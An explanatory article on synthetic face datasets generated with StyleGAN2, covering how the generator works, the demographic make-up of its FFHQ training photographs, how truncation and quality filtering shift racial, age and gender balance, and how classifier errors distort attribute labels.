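# Synthetic face datasets made with StyleGAN2 and the risks of training on them

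## What StyleGAN2 face datasets are and why people build them

A StyleGAN2 face dataset is a collection of photorealistic portraits of people who do not exist, made with StyleGAN2, an image generator that NVIDIA researchers released in December 2019. Developers use these datasets to train and test software for face analysis (estimating properties such as age or expression from a picture), face recognition (deciding whether two pictures show the same person), and distinguishing generated faces from photographs. StyleGAN2 can produce any number of portraits without anyone taking new photographs, but which uses the portraits suit depends largely on how the generator was trained.

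### How a generator learns to make faces

StyleGAN2 is a generative adversarial network (GAN), a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014). A GAN consists of two neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into an image. The discriminator, D, estimates the probability that an image is a photograph from the training collection. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each forcing the other to improve.

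Training alternates between the two. The training program first draws a batch of random lists and a batch of photographs, and adjusts D so that its scores rise on the photographs and fall on the generated images. It then draws new random lists and adjusts G so that D's scores on the generated images rise. G never receives a photograph. It improves because the program can calculate, working backwards through D, which small changes to G would have earned a better score. In symbols, both networks act on a single quantity:

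V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a photograph and E is the average over many draws. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it. Early in training, D rejects G's crude images with near certainty, so the second term is almost flat and G gets little guidance. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested adjusting G to raise log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same end point but gives a stronger signal at the start.

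They also proved that, for a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image the score p_data / (p_data + p_g), where p_data is how often such an image turns up among photographs and p_g is how often it turns up among generated images. Training ideally ends when the generator matches the photographs exactly, so that the score is one half everywhere and D can only guess. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, which real networks lack. In practice, if G trains too far ahead of D, it may turn many different random lists into the same image, which makes a dataset less varied. A GAN has no explicit formula for p_g, so a dataset builder can find out which faces are common or rare in its output only by examining a large sample.

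The best-known StyleGAN2 face model was trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 photographs. In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) describe how they collected it. They crawled the photo-sharing site Flickr for permissively licensed images, aligned and cropped the faces automatically, and used workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to remove statues and paintings. They acknowledge that FFHQ inherits Flickr's biases. A generator trained on FFHQ will tend to reproduce those biases, including the dataset's uneven racial make-up.

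### From random numbers to a face

The same 2018 paper introduced StyleGAN, the direct predecessor of StyleGAN2. Both models turn numbers into a picture in the same way, starting with z, a latent code of 512 random numbers drawn from a bell-curve distribution. A small eight-layer network, called the mapping network, converts z into w, a second list of 512 numbers.

The intermediate vector w helps separate properties of a face that are mixed together in z. For example, if the training photographs contain no long-haired men, the network has to curve the map from z to faces to leave out that combination, because the distribution of z is fixed and has no gaps. This also curves the directions for hair length and masculinity. The distribution of w can take any shape, so the mapping network can straighten out most of these curves. In practice, moving in a straight line through the space of w often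 changes one visible property of a face, such as its apparent age, more than the others. Much of the later work on labelled datasets relies on this.

A second, larger network, the synthesis network, generates the face. It starts every image from the same learned block of numbers, a 4 × 4 grid, and repeatedly doubles the resolution up to 1024 × 1024 pixels. At each resolution it applies filters that detect or draw patterns, and w controls how strongly each pattern counts. The settings it computes from w for each layer are the "styles" in the model's name. Karras and colleagues tested what the styles control by copying some of them from one generated face to another. Styles at 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 carried over pose, face shape, general hairstyle and eyeglasses. Those at 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 carried over smaller facial features and whether the eyes were open, and those from 64 × 64 upwards carried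 over mainly colour and fine texture. The network also adds random noise at every layer, which changes individual hairs, stubble and freckles but not pose or identity.

StyleGAN2 fixed faults in this scheme. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced the droplet-like blobs in most StyleGAN images to a step that rescaled each pattern map separately. They replaced it with a correction to the filters themselves. If v_ijk is a filter weight and s_i the style's scale for the i-th input map, StyleGAN2 first computes v′_ijk = s_i · v_ijk. It then divides v′_ijk by √(Σ v′_ijk² + ε), summing over i and k, where the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The style still changes the balance between patterns, but a strong style in one layer no longer overwhelms the next, and the droplets disappear. They also stopped training at low resolution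 first and adding layers later, because this had left teeth and eyes stuck in place while the rest of the face turned, and they enlarged the generator from 25 million to 30 million parameters.

On FFHQ, these changes lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 4.40 to 2.84. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of photographs, and a lower score means they are more alike. Recall, an estimate of how much of the training data the generator can reproduce, rose from 0.399 to 0.492. By that estimate, StyleGAN2 still could not reproduce about half the variety in FFHQ.

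Most people who draw faces from StyleGAN2 also apply truncation, which moves each code towards the average one before the synthesis network sees it:

w′ = w_mean + ψ(w − w_mean)

The number ψ (psi) sets how much of a face's difference from the average face is kept, with all of it kept at ψ = 1, half at 0.5 and none at 0. Codes far from the average correspond to faces that were rare in the training data, and StyleGAN2 often generates these badly, so a lower ψ gives cleaner images but less varied people. It also shifts the demographic mix towards people who resemble the average face.

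Training StyleGAN2 on FFHQ took nine days on eight GPUs, and the whole research project used about 51 years of single-GPU time. Karras and colleagues released the trained models, so dataset builders don't need to repeat this work. Generating a face takes one pass through the model's two networks.

### Pools, attribute labels and identity labels

Collections of such faces differ mainly in how they are labelled. An unlabelled collection contains only images, or images with technical annotations that don't describe the person's identity or attributes. The simplest way to make one is to sample faces at random. In *On the Applicability of Synthetic Data for Face Recognition*, Zhang, Grimmer and colleagues (2021) sampled 50,000 faces at each of several truncation settings to see whether StyleGAN2 images could replace photographs in tests of border-control systems.

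Synthetic Faces High Quality (SFHQ) is much larger, with about 425,000 images. David Beniaguev released it in 2022 under the GitHub name SelfishGene. According to *Synthetic Faces High Quality (SFHQ) dataset*, most of the pictures began as paintings, drawings, 3D models of heads and images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, rather than StyleGAN2 samples. Beniaguev used an encoder, a network that finds the StyleGAN2 code closest to a given picture, and then adjusted that code until the result looked like a photograph. One of the dataset's four parts does begin with StyleGAN2's own codes, sampled unusually far from the average (ψ above 1). Beniaguev moved these towards an encoded version of the same face, instead of towards the average as ordinary truncation does.

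Beniaguev then sorted the candidates by eye, with the help of a model trained to imitate his judgement, and removed near-duplicates. SFHQ includes 110 landmark points per face and maps that mark which pixels belong to hair, skin and so on, but no age, gender or identity labels. He says it has few hats, little jewellery and almost nothing covering a face except hair. A system trained on SFHQ alone would therefore be trained on few faces half hidden by a hand or a mask. He also writes that the set raises no privacy issues because every image is synthetic, but this overlooks the real people whose photographs were used to train the generator.

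In an attribute-labelled set, each image carries tags for visible properties. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, built one as part of a collection they call GenData. They generated random faces with StyleGAN2 and had Mechanical Turk workers mark each one for gender and black hair, which left them with about 9,000 labelled images. StyleGAN2 is an architecture, and the faces it generates depend on the photographs used to train each copy. Theirs was trained on CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, so the mix of people in GenData is weak evidence of what the FFHQ model produces.

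An identity-labelled set records which images are meant to show the same invented person. Face recognition needs these labels because a system cannot be trained or tested on recognising someone from a single picture of them. Random sampling does not reliably produce pairs of images of the same person, so Zhang and colleagues, who sampled this way, could compare only images of different people. *SynMulti-PIE*, from the Swiss research institute Idiap, has 18 images of each of 10,000 invented people, varying in pose, lighting and expression, or 180,000 in total.

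### Why people build them

The most immediate reason people build synthetic face datasets is that many collections of real photographs have been withdrawn. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen photo collections used to train face recognition, and the original distributors no longer offer ten of them. The ten include MS-Celeb-1M, with ten million pictures of about 100,000 people, and VGGFace2, with 3.3 million pictures of about 9,000. Researchers can usually still find copies online, but leading computer vision conferences now caution authors against using retracted data.

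Consent is the main issue behind the withdrawals, since most of the large collections were taken from the open web without asking the people in them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act treat facial data as a protected biometric identifier, which makes scraping legally risky as well as ethically doubtful. The law also restricts organisations that hold photographs legitimately. Zhang and colleagues turned to StyleGAN2 because European rules bar the use of border-control photographs for anything except their original purpose, yet border systems still need large-scale testing. Generated faces keep real people out of the new dataset, but the generator is still trained on photographs of real people, and a permissive licence on a Flickr photograph does not mean the person in it agreed to this use.

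Labelling is expensive too. Borsukiewicz and colleagues point out that mass collection brings in mislabelled pictures that are costly to correct, and that errors survive even in LFW, a standard test set. Some kinds of photographs are also very scarce, such as pictures of the same person at many ages. *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space* (Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel, 2025) addressed that shortage with 20,000 invented people in ten age variations each. Computer-rendered 3D heads are an alternative that needs no separate labelling, because the software sets the pose and lighting. But Borsukiewicz and colleagues cite one estimate that puts the cost of rendering at $7,200 per 100,000 images.

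Builders also hope to control who appears in a dataset. Scraped collections over-represent some groups, and a generator could in principle fill the gaps, but with StyleGAN2 this takes extra work. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026), which uses the model to give simulated pedestrians varied faces, notes that StyleGAN2 by default offers no control over age or gender, and that the mix follows the training data. To change the mix, the researchers generated 5,000 faces, found for each attribute the flat boundary in the space of w that best separates faces with it from faces without it, and moved codes across that boundary.

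### Images without labels

Finding such a boundary requires knowing which of the 5,000 faces have the attribute. The central difficulty with every StyleGAN2 dataset is that the generator produces only images, so the labels have to come from somewhere else. The generator's training used no information about age, gender or identity, since the discriminator classified pictures only as real or generated.

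Unlike a person in a photograph, a generated face has no date of birth or name that someone can check. It has only an apparent age, and its race and gender are whatever viewers or a classifier perceive, so the builder must decide who or what will assign the labels. Teo and colleagues used human workers. *StyleGAN2 Distillation for Feed-forward Image Manipulation*, which released gender and age sets of StyleGAN2 faces in 2020, took its labels from a proprietary classifier and published the finished sets so that others could reproduce the work without that classifier. For identity, builders usually rely on a face recognition model. Luevano and colleagues used two to find how far they could age a face before the models stopped matching it to the same person.

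These classifiers were generally trained on photographs of real people, and their mistakes pass into the dataset. Teo and colleagues found that even with a gender classifier that was about 97% accurate, the estimated gender balance of StyleGAN2's output was off by 4.98% relative to human labels. With other classifiers and attributes, the error reached 17.13%. Errors of this size are larger than some of the fairness improvements that earlier papers reported using the same method.

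### StyleGAN2 in 2026

Most new synthetic face datasets use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, usually following a text prompt. Of the 25 synthetic recognition datasets that Borsukiewicz and colleagues reviewed, all three from 2021 and 2022 came from GANs, while ten of the fourteen from 2024 and 2025 used diffusion in whole or in part. The two with the highest reported accuracy, VariFace and VIGFace, are both diffusion sets. VariFace reached 95.67%, compared with 94.70% for CASIA-WebFace, a widely used set of real photographs, but its images have not been released. GANs are still competitive, since the best publicly available set, Vec2Face at 93.52%, is GAN-based by the review's classification.

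Prompts also change how faces are labelled. Idiap's *FairFaceGen* used two text-to-image models, Flux.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, with prompts for faces balanced across age, race and gender, so every image comes with an intended label. *FLUXSynID* also uses a Flux model. Intended labels may not match the images, though, and Teo and colleagues found that prompts with nearly the same meaning could give markedly different gender balances.

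StyleGAN2 nonetheless remains in use. The pedestrian work dates from May 2026, and Luevano and colleagues chose the model in 2025 because its space of codes allows direct edits without retraining a network or collecting large labelled sets. Some newer collections also include its images. *AI-Face* (Lin, Santosh and colleagues, 2024), for example, combines more than a million images of GAN, diffusion and real faces, with demographic annotations, to test whether detectors of generated faces work equally well for everyone. NVIDIA still offers the trained networks for download. Its *StyleGAN2 pretrained models* page gives their intended application as content generation, such as making images of people and animals. Under intended users it mentions only the reproduction of results, and it lists the potential risks as "None Known". It does not mention training other systems on the generated faces.

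## Choosing the generator and its sampling settings

The photographs used to train the generator and the amount of truncation largely determine which groups of people appear in a StyleGAN2 dataset. Builders choose both before labeling any faces, so a group can disappear from the dataset unnoticed. Looking at the images is unlikely to reveal this, because truncated faces usually look better than untruncated ones.

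In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) tested both choices in one set of experiments on perceived race. They used StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN2 that can learn from fewer images.

### Who is in FFHQ

Most builders start from the released FFHQ model, so the make-up of FFHQ matters more than that of any other training set. Maluleke and colleagues drew 1,000 FFHQ photographs at random and asked Mechanical Turk workers to label each face as Black, white, neither of these, or impossible to determine. The result was 69% white, 4% Black and 27% neither. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) estimates from United Nations figures that about 17% of the world's people are Black and about 11% white. These estimates are rough because the method assigns most countries to a single category, but that doesn't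 explain so wide a gap between FFHQ and the world population.

The workers' labels are also rough. Maluleke and colleagues checked them on 1,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 faces already labeled by race, and found 76% agreement. Workers were most consistent on Black and white faces, so the researchers merged all the other categories into one.

Pries, Bhulai and van der Mei (2022), in *Evaluating a face generator from a human perspective*, ran an automatic classifier with six categories on all of FFHQ. It labelled 58% of the faces white, 20% Asian, 11% Latino, 5% Black, 5% Middle Eastern and 2% Indian. The white share is probably lower than in the workers' labels because the classifier had Latino and Middle Eastern categories for faces that some workers would have called white.

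FFHQ is uneven by age too. Harvey (2023), in *FFHQ Dataset*, a critical review for Exposing.ai, gives counts from a later dataset that added ages to the photographs. About half of the faces are between 18 and 36, and only 4% are over 60. Children under 12 make up 15%, but those from 12 to 18 only 3%. The photographs come from 14,522 Flickr accounts, or nearly five faces per account, so they reflect the surroundings of far fewer photographers than the size of the set suggests.

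The documentation that comes with the generator covers little of this. The only measure against unwanted bias that NVIDIA lists for its StyleGAN2 models is the use of FFHQ, with its images "of different ages and races". That description is accurate, but it would fit almost any large collection. On its *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)* page, NVIDIA also asks people not to use the photographs to develop face recognition, which matters to builders who plan to train it.

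### Changing the photographs changes the skew

The training photographs influence who appears more than the generator's design does. *Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models* (Muñoz, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) compared five generators, two trained on FFHQ and three on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The CelebA generators were a StyleGAN2 and two diffusion models. The FFHQ generators produced more male faces and the CelebA generators more female faces, by 70% or more in one case. All five produced mostly white faces and people between 20 and 40, and the white share passed 80% for CelebA. The two StyleGAN2 models skewed towards opposite genders, each in the same direction as the other generators trained on its dataset.

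The training data also affects the ages of the generated faces. In *On the Biometric Capacity of Generative Face Models*, Boddeti, Sreekumar and Ross (2023) sampled 50,000 faces from a StyleGAN2-ADA model trained on FFHQ. Most looked 20 to 40, but many looked under 20, which the researchers attributed to the care FFHQ's makers took to include a wide range of ages. Models trained on celebrity portraits produced far fewer young people.

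One option for builders who don't want FFHQ's mix of faces is a commercial generator with a more deliberately chosen training set. Boddeti and colleagues include one in their study, from the company Generated Photos. It is based on StyleGAN and was trained on studio photos of human models chosen to span gender and ethnicity. The faces it generates still cluster between ages 20 and 40, and builders have to trust a training set that outsiders cannot inspect.

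The other option is to train a new generator on a chosen mix of photographs. Maluleke and colleagues did this with only 12,000 images per model, but their models produced faces at 128 × 128 pixels, compared with 1024 × 1024 for the FFHQ model. The lower resolution would be enough for some recognition systems, which shrink faces to about that size, but not for work on skin texture or fine expression.

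### The generator keeps the mix it was given

In 2022, it was an open question whether a GAN's output would keep the mix of faces chosen for its training set. GANs can drop rare kinds of image, so a minority in the training photographs might have made up a smaller share of the output, even without truncation.

Maluleke and colleagues drew three sets of 12,000 photographs from FairFace, with Black and white faces in ratios of 80 to 20, 50 to 50 and 20 to 80. They trained a StyleGAN2-ADA model on each set with identical settings, then generated images from these three models and from an FFHQ model. Workers labelled 1,000 images per generator. Three workers answered each question, and the researchers discarded answers from anyone who failed hidden test questions. The table gives the Black share among faces labelled either Black or white, so the FFHQ figure is slightly higher than the 4% share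 of all faces.

| Training photographs | Black share in training | Black share in generated images (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace 80/20 | 80% | 78.4% ± 3.1 |
| FairFace 50/50 | 50% | 51.3% ± 3.7 |
| FairFace 20/80 | 20% | 20.7% ± 3.1 |
| FFHQ | about 5.5% | 5.7% ± 1.7 |

In every case the training share falls inside the interval for the generated images. Maluleke and colleagues conclude that the generators preserve the mix. The data support this for the ratio of Black to white faces, though a drift smaller than about three percentage points would have gone undetected.

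The width of the intervals implies that workers labelled only about 650 to 700 of each 1,000 FairFace-style images as Black or white, although every training photograph carried one of those two labels. They labelled the rest "neither" or "cannot determine". Some of that is ordinary disagreement between labellers, and some of it comes from badly generated faces. A builder who trains on a two-group mix should expect people to place a sizeable share of the output outside both groups.

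Pries and colleagues had much larger samples, and their figures suggest that the smallest groups may shrink. They classified 100,000 untruncated faces that NVIDIA had published and found nearly the same racial mix as in FFHQ, except that the share classified as Indian was 1.0%, down from 1.8% in FFHQ. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference in samples that large. The fall is smaller, from 4.3% to 3.7%, if one averages the classifier's probabilities for each category instead of counting only its top choice. So the fall may be partly due to faces looking less clearly Indian to the classifier.

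### What truncation removes

Maluleke and colleagues had workers label 1,000 images from the FFHQ model at each of three truncation settings. With no truncation (ψ = 1), workers labeled 4% of the images as Black, the same share as in the photographs. At ψ = 0.5, that share fell to 0% and the white share rose.

If a sample of 1,000 images at ψ = 0.5 contains no Black faces, the generator may still produce them at that setting, but only rarely. If their true share is p, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent images is (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The true share is therefore at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A dataset of 50,000 faces generated at this setting would then contain at most about 150 Black faces, compared with 2,000 at the untruncated rate of 4%. Divided by gender and four age groups, 150 faces would average about 19 per group, which is too few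 to train on or to measure an error rate with.

The bound holds only if the count is exactly zero, but Maluleke and colleagues report whole percentages, so a published 0% could mean up to four images in 1,000. If there were four, the upper limit would rise to about 0.9%, or about 450 faces in 50,000.

Pries and colleagues provide a check, because NVIDIA also published 100,000 faces at ψ = 0.5. The table shows each face's most probable category according to their classifier.

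| Perceived race | FFHQ photographs | Generated, ψ = 1 | Generated, ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.8% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Asian | 19.6% | 20.7% | 10.3% |
| Latino | 10.6% | 10.6% | 7.4% |
| Black | 5.1% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 5.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Indian | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

The Black share at ψ = 0.5 is 0.84%, above the 0.3% limit but within the looser one. Classifier error could account for part of the difference, since mislabelling one non-Black face in 200 would add half a percentage point. Even if 0.84% is right, a 50,000-image set would contain about 420 Black faces, compared with about 2,760 without truncation. The two studies disagree about whether truncation removes nearly all Black faces or about five-sixths of them, but the decision about truncation would be the same for most uses.

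The table also shows large drops in shares other than the Black share. The Asian share halves and the Indian share falls by two-thirds. The Asian drop, about ten percentage points, is the largest in absolute terms, and a builder who checks only the Black and white shares would miss it.

Truncation favours white faces here only because the average face in FFHQ is that of a white adult. When Maluleke and colleagues truncated the model they had trained on 80% Black faces, its output became more heavily Black. They call this bias symmetric because it exaggerates whichever group is in the majority. Truncating a balanced generator should therefore skew its racial mix less, though it would still reduce variety within each group.

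### Reading the automatic classifier

The result about the 80% Black model relies on labels from software rather than people. Labelling faces by hand at many truncation settings would have been expensive, so Maluleke and colleagues trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, to sort faces into Black, white and other. They trained it on FairFace and on faces generated by models trained on a single group, then ran it on 10,000 images at each of eleven settings from ψ = 0 to ψ = 1.

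Maluleke and colleagues report an accuracy of 84% for the classifier. They explain in their supplement that this is its agreement with FairFace's own labels on the 1,000 photographs that the workers had also labelled. The classifier learned from FairFace labels, which gave it an advantage over the workers, so it is not surprising that it scored higher than their 76%.

The classifier's agreement with the workers looks quite different. The paper reports it in a confusion matrix, a grid that compares two sets of labels for the same images. The rows are the workers' labels, the columns are the classifier's, and each row adds up to 100%. Of the faces that workers called Black, the classifier labelled 92.4% Black. Of those they called white, it labelled only 50.0% white and 49.3% other. These are percentages of the faces in each of the workers' categories, so they do not show that half of the classifier's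 white labels were wrong.

The classifier undercounts white faces by a wide margin, so its estimate of the white share at any one setting is too low. The trend across settings is more reliable than any single estimate, because the same error applies at every setting and the estimated white share still rises as truncation increases. Anyone who reuses a race classifier to audit a generated dataset should check it against human labels for each group separately, since an overall accuracy of 84% would not have revealed this problem.

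### Why people truncate anyway

Truncation remains popular because it makes the images look better. Maluleke and colleagues showed workers pairs of faces from the FFHQ model and asked which was more likely to be fake. Workers picked the untruncated face over one generated at ψ = 0.5 in 58.7% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. They picked the untruncated face over one at 0.75 in 55.4% of pairs, and the face at 0.75 over one at 0.5 in 52.5%.

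These gains are modest, since workers still found the untruncated face more convincing over 40% of the time. Lowering the truncation parameter from 1 to 0.75 brings more than half of the benefit, which suggests that a builder who needs some truncation can stop well short of 0.5, though the racial mix already shifts at 0.75. Whether a training set needs convincing faces depends on its purpose, and a few blurred ears may matter less than leaving out a tenth of the population.

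The workers' judgments were themselves uneven across races. In a control experiment, Maluleke and colleagues showed them 1,700 pairs of real FairFace photographs, one of a Black person and one of a white person. Workers picked the white person's photograph as the more real in 55.2% of pairs (±2.3 points). The photographs of Black people may have been of lower technical quality, or the workers may have judged faces of their own race more favourably. The researchers did not collect the demographics of their 59 workers, so they could not separate the two explanations.

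Many builders clean a dataset by keeping the best-looking images, chosen by eye or with a scoring model that imitates human judgement, and this can change the dataset's racial balance. Maluleke and colleagues ranked 3,000 faces from their three FairFace generators by perceived quality, using 54,000 comparisons. Black and white faces each made up about a third of the pool. In the top quarter of the ranking, 48.4% were white and 26.3% were Black. In the bottom quarter, 15.2% were white and 32.1% were Black, and most of the rest were images whose race the workers could not determine. Keeping only the top quarter would have turned an even split into nearly two white faces for every Black face, even without truncation.

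Selecting faces by automatic quality scores can skew a dataset's demographics. In *Sampling Strategies for Mitigating Bias in Face Synthesis Methods*, Maragkoudakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) generated 5,000 faces with the FFHQ model and ranked them with GIQA, which scores the quality of generated images. Most of the top 50 were white adult men, and most of the bottom 50 were children of colour. The wider set had the same imbalance by age and gender, and it was stronger among higher-scoring images.

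FID scores did not predict which generators' images workers would prefer. The three FairFace generators scored nearly the same (5.60, 5.63 and 5.68), but workers consistently preferred images from the generators trained on more white faces, by up to 53.9% to 46.1%.

Some evidence suggests that a generator makes better faces of a group when more of its training photographs show that group. After adjusting for how common each group was, Maluleke and colleagues found that the best-ranked white faces came mostly from the generator trained on 80% white photographs, and the best-ranked Black faces came most often from the one trained on 80% Black photographs. But each of these results rests on ten images, and over the whole ranking the quality of Black faces hardly varied with the training mix. The effect of a balanced training set on which groups appear in the generated faces is therefore a stronger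 reason to use one than its effect on the quality of each face.

### Age, gender and combinations of attributes

Truncation affects other attributes as well as race. Pries and colleagues found that faces generated at ψ = 0.5 were younger and more often female than those in FFHQ, with straighter or more symmetrical heads. Without truncation, all of these attributes closely matched the FFHQ photographs.

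Their classifier skipped any image in which its face detector found no face. It skipped about 10% of both the photographs and the untruncated images, but a far smaller share of the images generated at ψ = 0.5. After looking through the failures, they suspected that glasses, hats, turned heads, covered eyes and young children were causing them. Truncation therefore appears to remove many of the difficult cases that a detector or recognition system most needs to train on.

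Estimates of gender in the FFHQ model's output disagree, sometimes badly:

- Karakas, Dirik and colleagues (2022), in *FairStyle*, measured 42% male.
- Boddeti and colleagues found slightly more men than women in StyleGAN2-ADA output.
- Maragkoudakis and colleagues found 2.63 men for every woman, which is about 72% male.

All three sampled generators were trained on the same 70,000 photographs, but a different classifier labeled the faces from each. Sampling settings may also contribute to the differences in reported gender balance, since truncation raises the share of women. Running a single classifier on both the photographs and the generated faces gives a more useful comparison. Karakas and colleagues did this and got 42% male for both. A builder who runs a classifier only on the generated faces could easily mistake a property of the classifier for the gender balance of the dataset.

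The direction of the age imbalance is not disputed. Maragkoudakis and colleagues split their 5,000 faces into four age groups, and the largest had 21 times as many faces as the smallest. The range of expressions is also narrow. Muñoz and colleagues found mostly happy or neutral faces, which limits the model's usefulness for building datasets of anger, fear or disgust.

Skews in combinations of attributes are harder to spot, because each attribute can look fine by itself. Karakas and colleagues compared FFHQ with faces from the model and found that the share of people wearing glasses barely changed, from 22% to 20%. But women with glasses fell from 8% of all images to 5%, while men with glasses rose from 14% to 15%. The ratio of men to women among people with glasses therefore rose from less than two to one in the photographs to three to one in the generated faces.

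In a dataset of 50,000 images, that gives about 2,500 women and 7,500 men with glasses. A gender classifier trained on this set could learn to treat glasses as a sign of being male, and would then make more mistakes on women who wear them. A summary listing only the proportions of men and of people with glasses would look almost normal.

Rarer combinations of attributes can disappear entirely. Muñoz and colleagues found that one of their CelebA models, a diffusion model, produced only female faces in the 10 to 19 age range, as judged by a classifier. Dataset builders can check for such gaps by counting pairs of attributes, starting with pairs that involve the dataset's intended label. If some counts are too low, they can rebalance the output by changing the sampling or editing the latent codes, though both methods depend on classifiers that may be wrong for the same rare groups.

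### How current text-to-image models compare

Switching to a newer kind of generator does not remove these problems. Wei and colleagues audited eight text-to-image diffusion models released between 2023 and 2025, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. They generated 1,000 portraits with each model from a prompt that named no age, race or gender, used a classifier to estimate those attributes, and compared the results with the world's population.

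People aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces in six of the eight models. Three models produced over 80% white faces, and four produced fewer than 1% Black faces, compared with 4% to 5% for the untruncated FFHQ model. Four models produced mostly male faces, two produced mostly female faces, and two were roughly balanced. Western and Chinese models showed similar patterns overall.

Some combinations of age, race and gender were also underrepresented. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces on average, against the 5.3% expected from the world's population, and four of the models produced none. In FLUX, one of the audited models, 36% of the faces were female and 8.8% were Black, but only 1.9% were young Black women, below the roughly 2.5% expected if age, race and gender were unrelated in the model's output.

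Wei and colleagues also found that adding an emotion to the prompt changed who appeared. Prompts for sadness and fear shifted the faces towards white, middle-aged men. An expression dataset built this way would have emotion labels that partly correlate with race, age and gender.

Naming a group in the prompt works fairly well. When Wei and colleagues prompted for specific combinations of gender, race and age, the classifier's gender estimates almost always matched the request, although its age estimates were often off by one category.

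## Labelling attributes such as age, gender and expression

StyleGAN2 produces images without labels, so a dataset builder has to add them, usually in one of four ways. The builder can run an attribute classifier on each image, ask people to label it, move the latent code in a direction that changes one attribute and label the image according to that change, or train a generator on images already sorted into classes. All four methods ultimately depend on people's judgement of how a face looks, but they differ in when that judgement is made and how many images a single mistake affects.

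### What the label refers to

A generated face has no actual age, so a label of "34 years old" can only mean that viewers or a classifier would estimate its age at about 34. Researchers cannot check the label against a recorded age, as they can for many photographs. Expression labels have a milder version of the same problem. A photographer can ask an actor to look afraid or ask a volunteer what they felt, but a generated face has no instruction or feeling to check the label against.

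Some labels are closer to measurements. In *InterFaceGAN*, a study of how GANs arrange facial attributes in their latent codes, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) calculated which way a head was turned from the positions of five points on the face. In *ChildGAN*, Farooq, Yao and colleagues (2023) used StyleGAN2 to make about 324,000 images of synthetic children, some of them blinking. They checked the blinks with the eye aspect ratio, roughly the height of the eye opening divided by its width. In one example, the ratio fell from 0.44 to 0.12 as the eyes closed.

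Labels for age group, gender and expression are subjective and often come from an older dataset. A common source is CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that a professional labelling company marked with 40 yes-or-no labels each. In *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020) looked at examples for 26 of these labels. For six, including straight hair and big lips, they often disagreed with the label and could not tell positive examples from negative ones. Another six depended on the person's perceived gender. For example, some men labelled "young" looked clearly older than some women labelled "not young".

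These labelling quirks can carry over from one dataset to another. Shen and colleagues trained their attribute classifier on CelebA and used it to find the direction in a generator's latent codes that makes faces look older. A builder who uses that direction on an FFHQ model inherits the way CelebA labels youth, with a different threshold for men and women, even though the builder's dataset contains no CelebA photographs.

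### Running a classifier on the images

The easiest way to label attributes is to generate a large pool of faces and sort them with a classifier. In *Balanced Face Dataset*, Mekonnen (2023) generated 180,000 faces with StyleGAN, sorted them by perceived race and kept 10,000 per group. The classifier was an existing face network fine-tuned on UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. It mislabelled about one in five held-out photographs (80.12% accuracy).

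Mekonnen used other models to label smiles and eye state, then relabelled images by hand where those models had low confidence. This is a sensible use of limited time, but mistakes the models made with high confidence stay in the dataset.

An overall accuracy also gives little idea of how good the labels are for a small group, as the race classifier of Maluleke and colleagues showed. Two other numbers matter more. Sensitivity is the proportion of the group's members that the classifier tags correctly, and specificity is the proportion of everyone else that it correctly leaves untagged. If p is the group's true share of the images, then the share that the classifier tags is:

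tagged share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.97, and tags 4% of the images as members of a rare group. The group's true share is then (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.88 − 0.03) = 0.01 / 0.85, or about 1.2%, which is less than a third of the tagged share. In a dataset of 50,000 images, the classifier would tag about 2,000 as members of the group, of which about 520 would be correct and 1,480 wrong. It would also miss about 70 members.

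| | Tagged | Not tagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a member of the group | 520 | 70 | 590 |
| Does not | 1,480 | 47,930 | 49,410 |
| Total | 2,000 | 48,000 | 50,000 |

Only 520 of the 2,000 tags, about a quarter, are correct. An error rate of three in every hundred faces is respectable, but wrong tags outnumber correct ones because nearly 50,000 faces are outside the group and fewer than 600 are inside it.

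A model trained on the 2,000 images as examples of the group is trained mostly on other people. The wrong tags also distort measured error rates. If another system were right on 70% of the group and 95% of everyone else, its measured accuracy on the tagged images would be about 88%, so most of the 25-point gap would not show up in the results.

### Checking the tags by hand

The formula alone is not a reliable fix when a group is rare, because small changes in specificity change the estimate a lot. With a specificity of 0.98 instead of 0.97, the same 4% tagging rate would give an estimated true share of 2.3%. With 0.96, the estimate would be zero. A test on 1,000 photographs of people outside the group measures a specificity of 0.97 only to within about one percentage point, so the estimate could fall anywhere between zero and about 2.4%.

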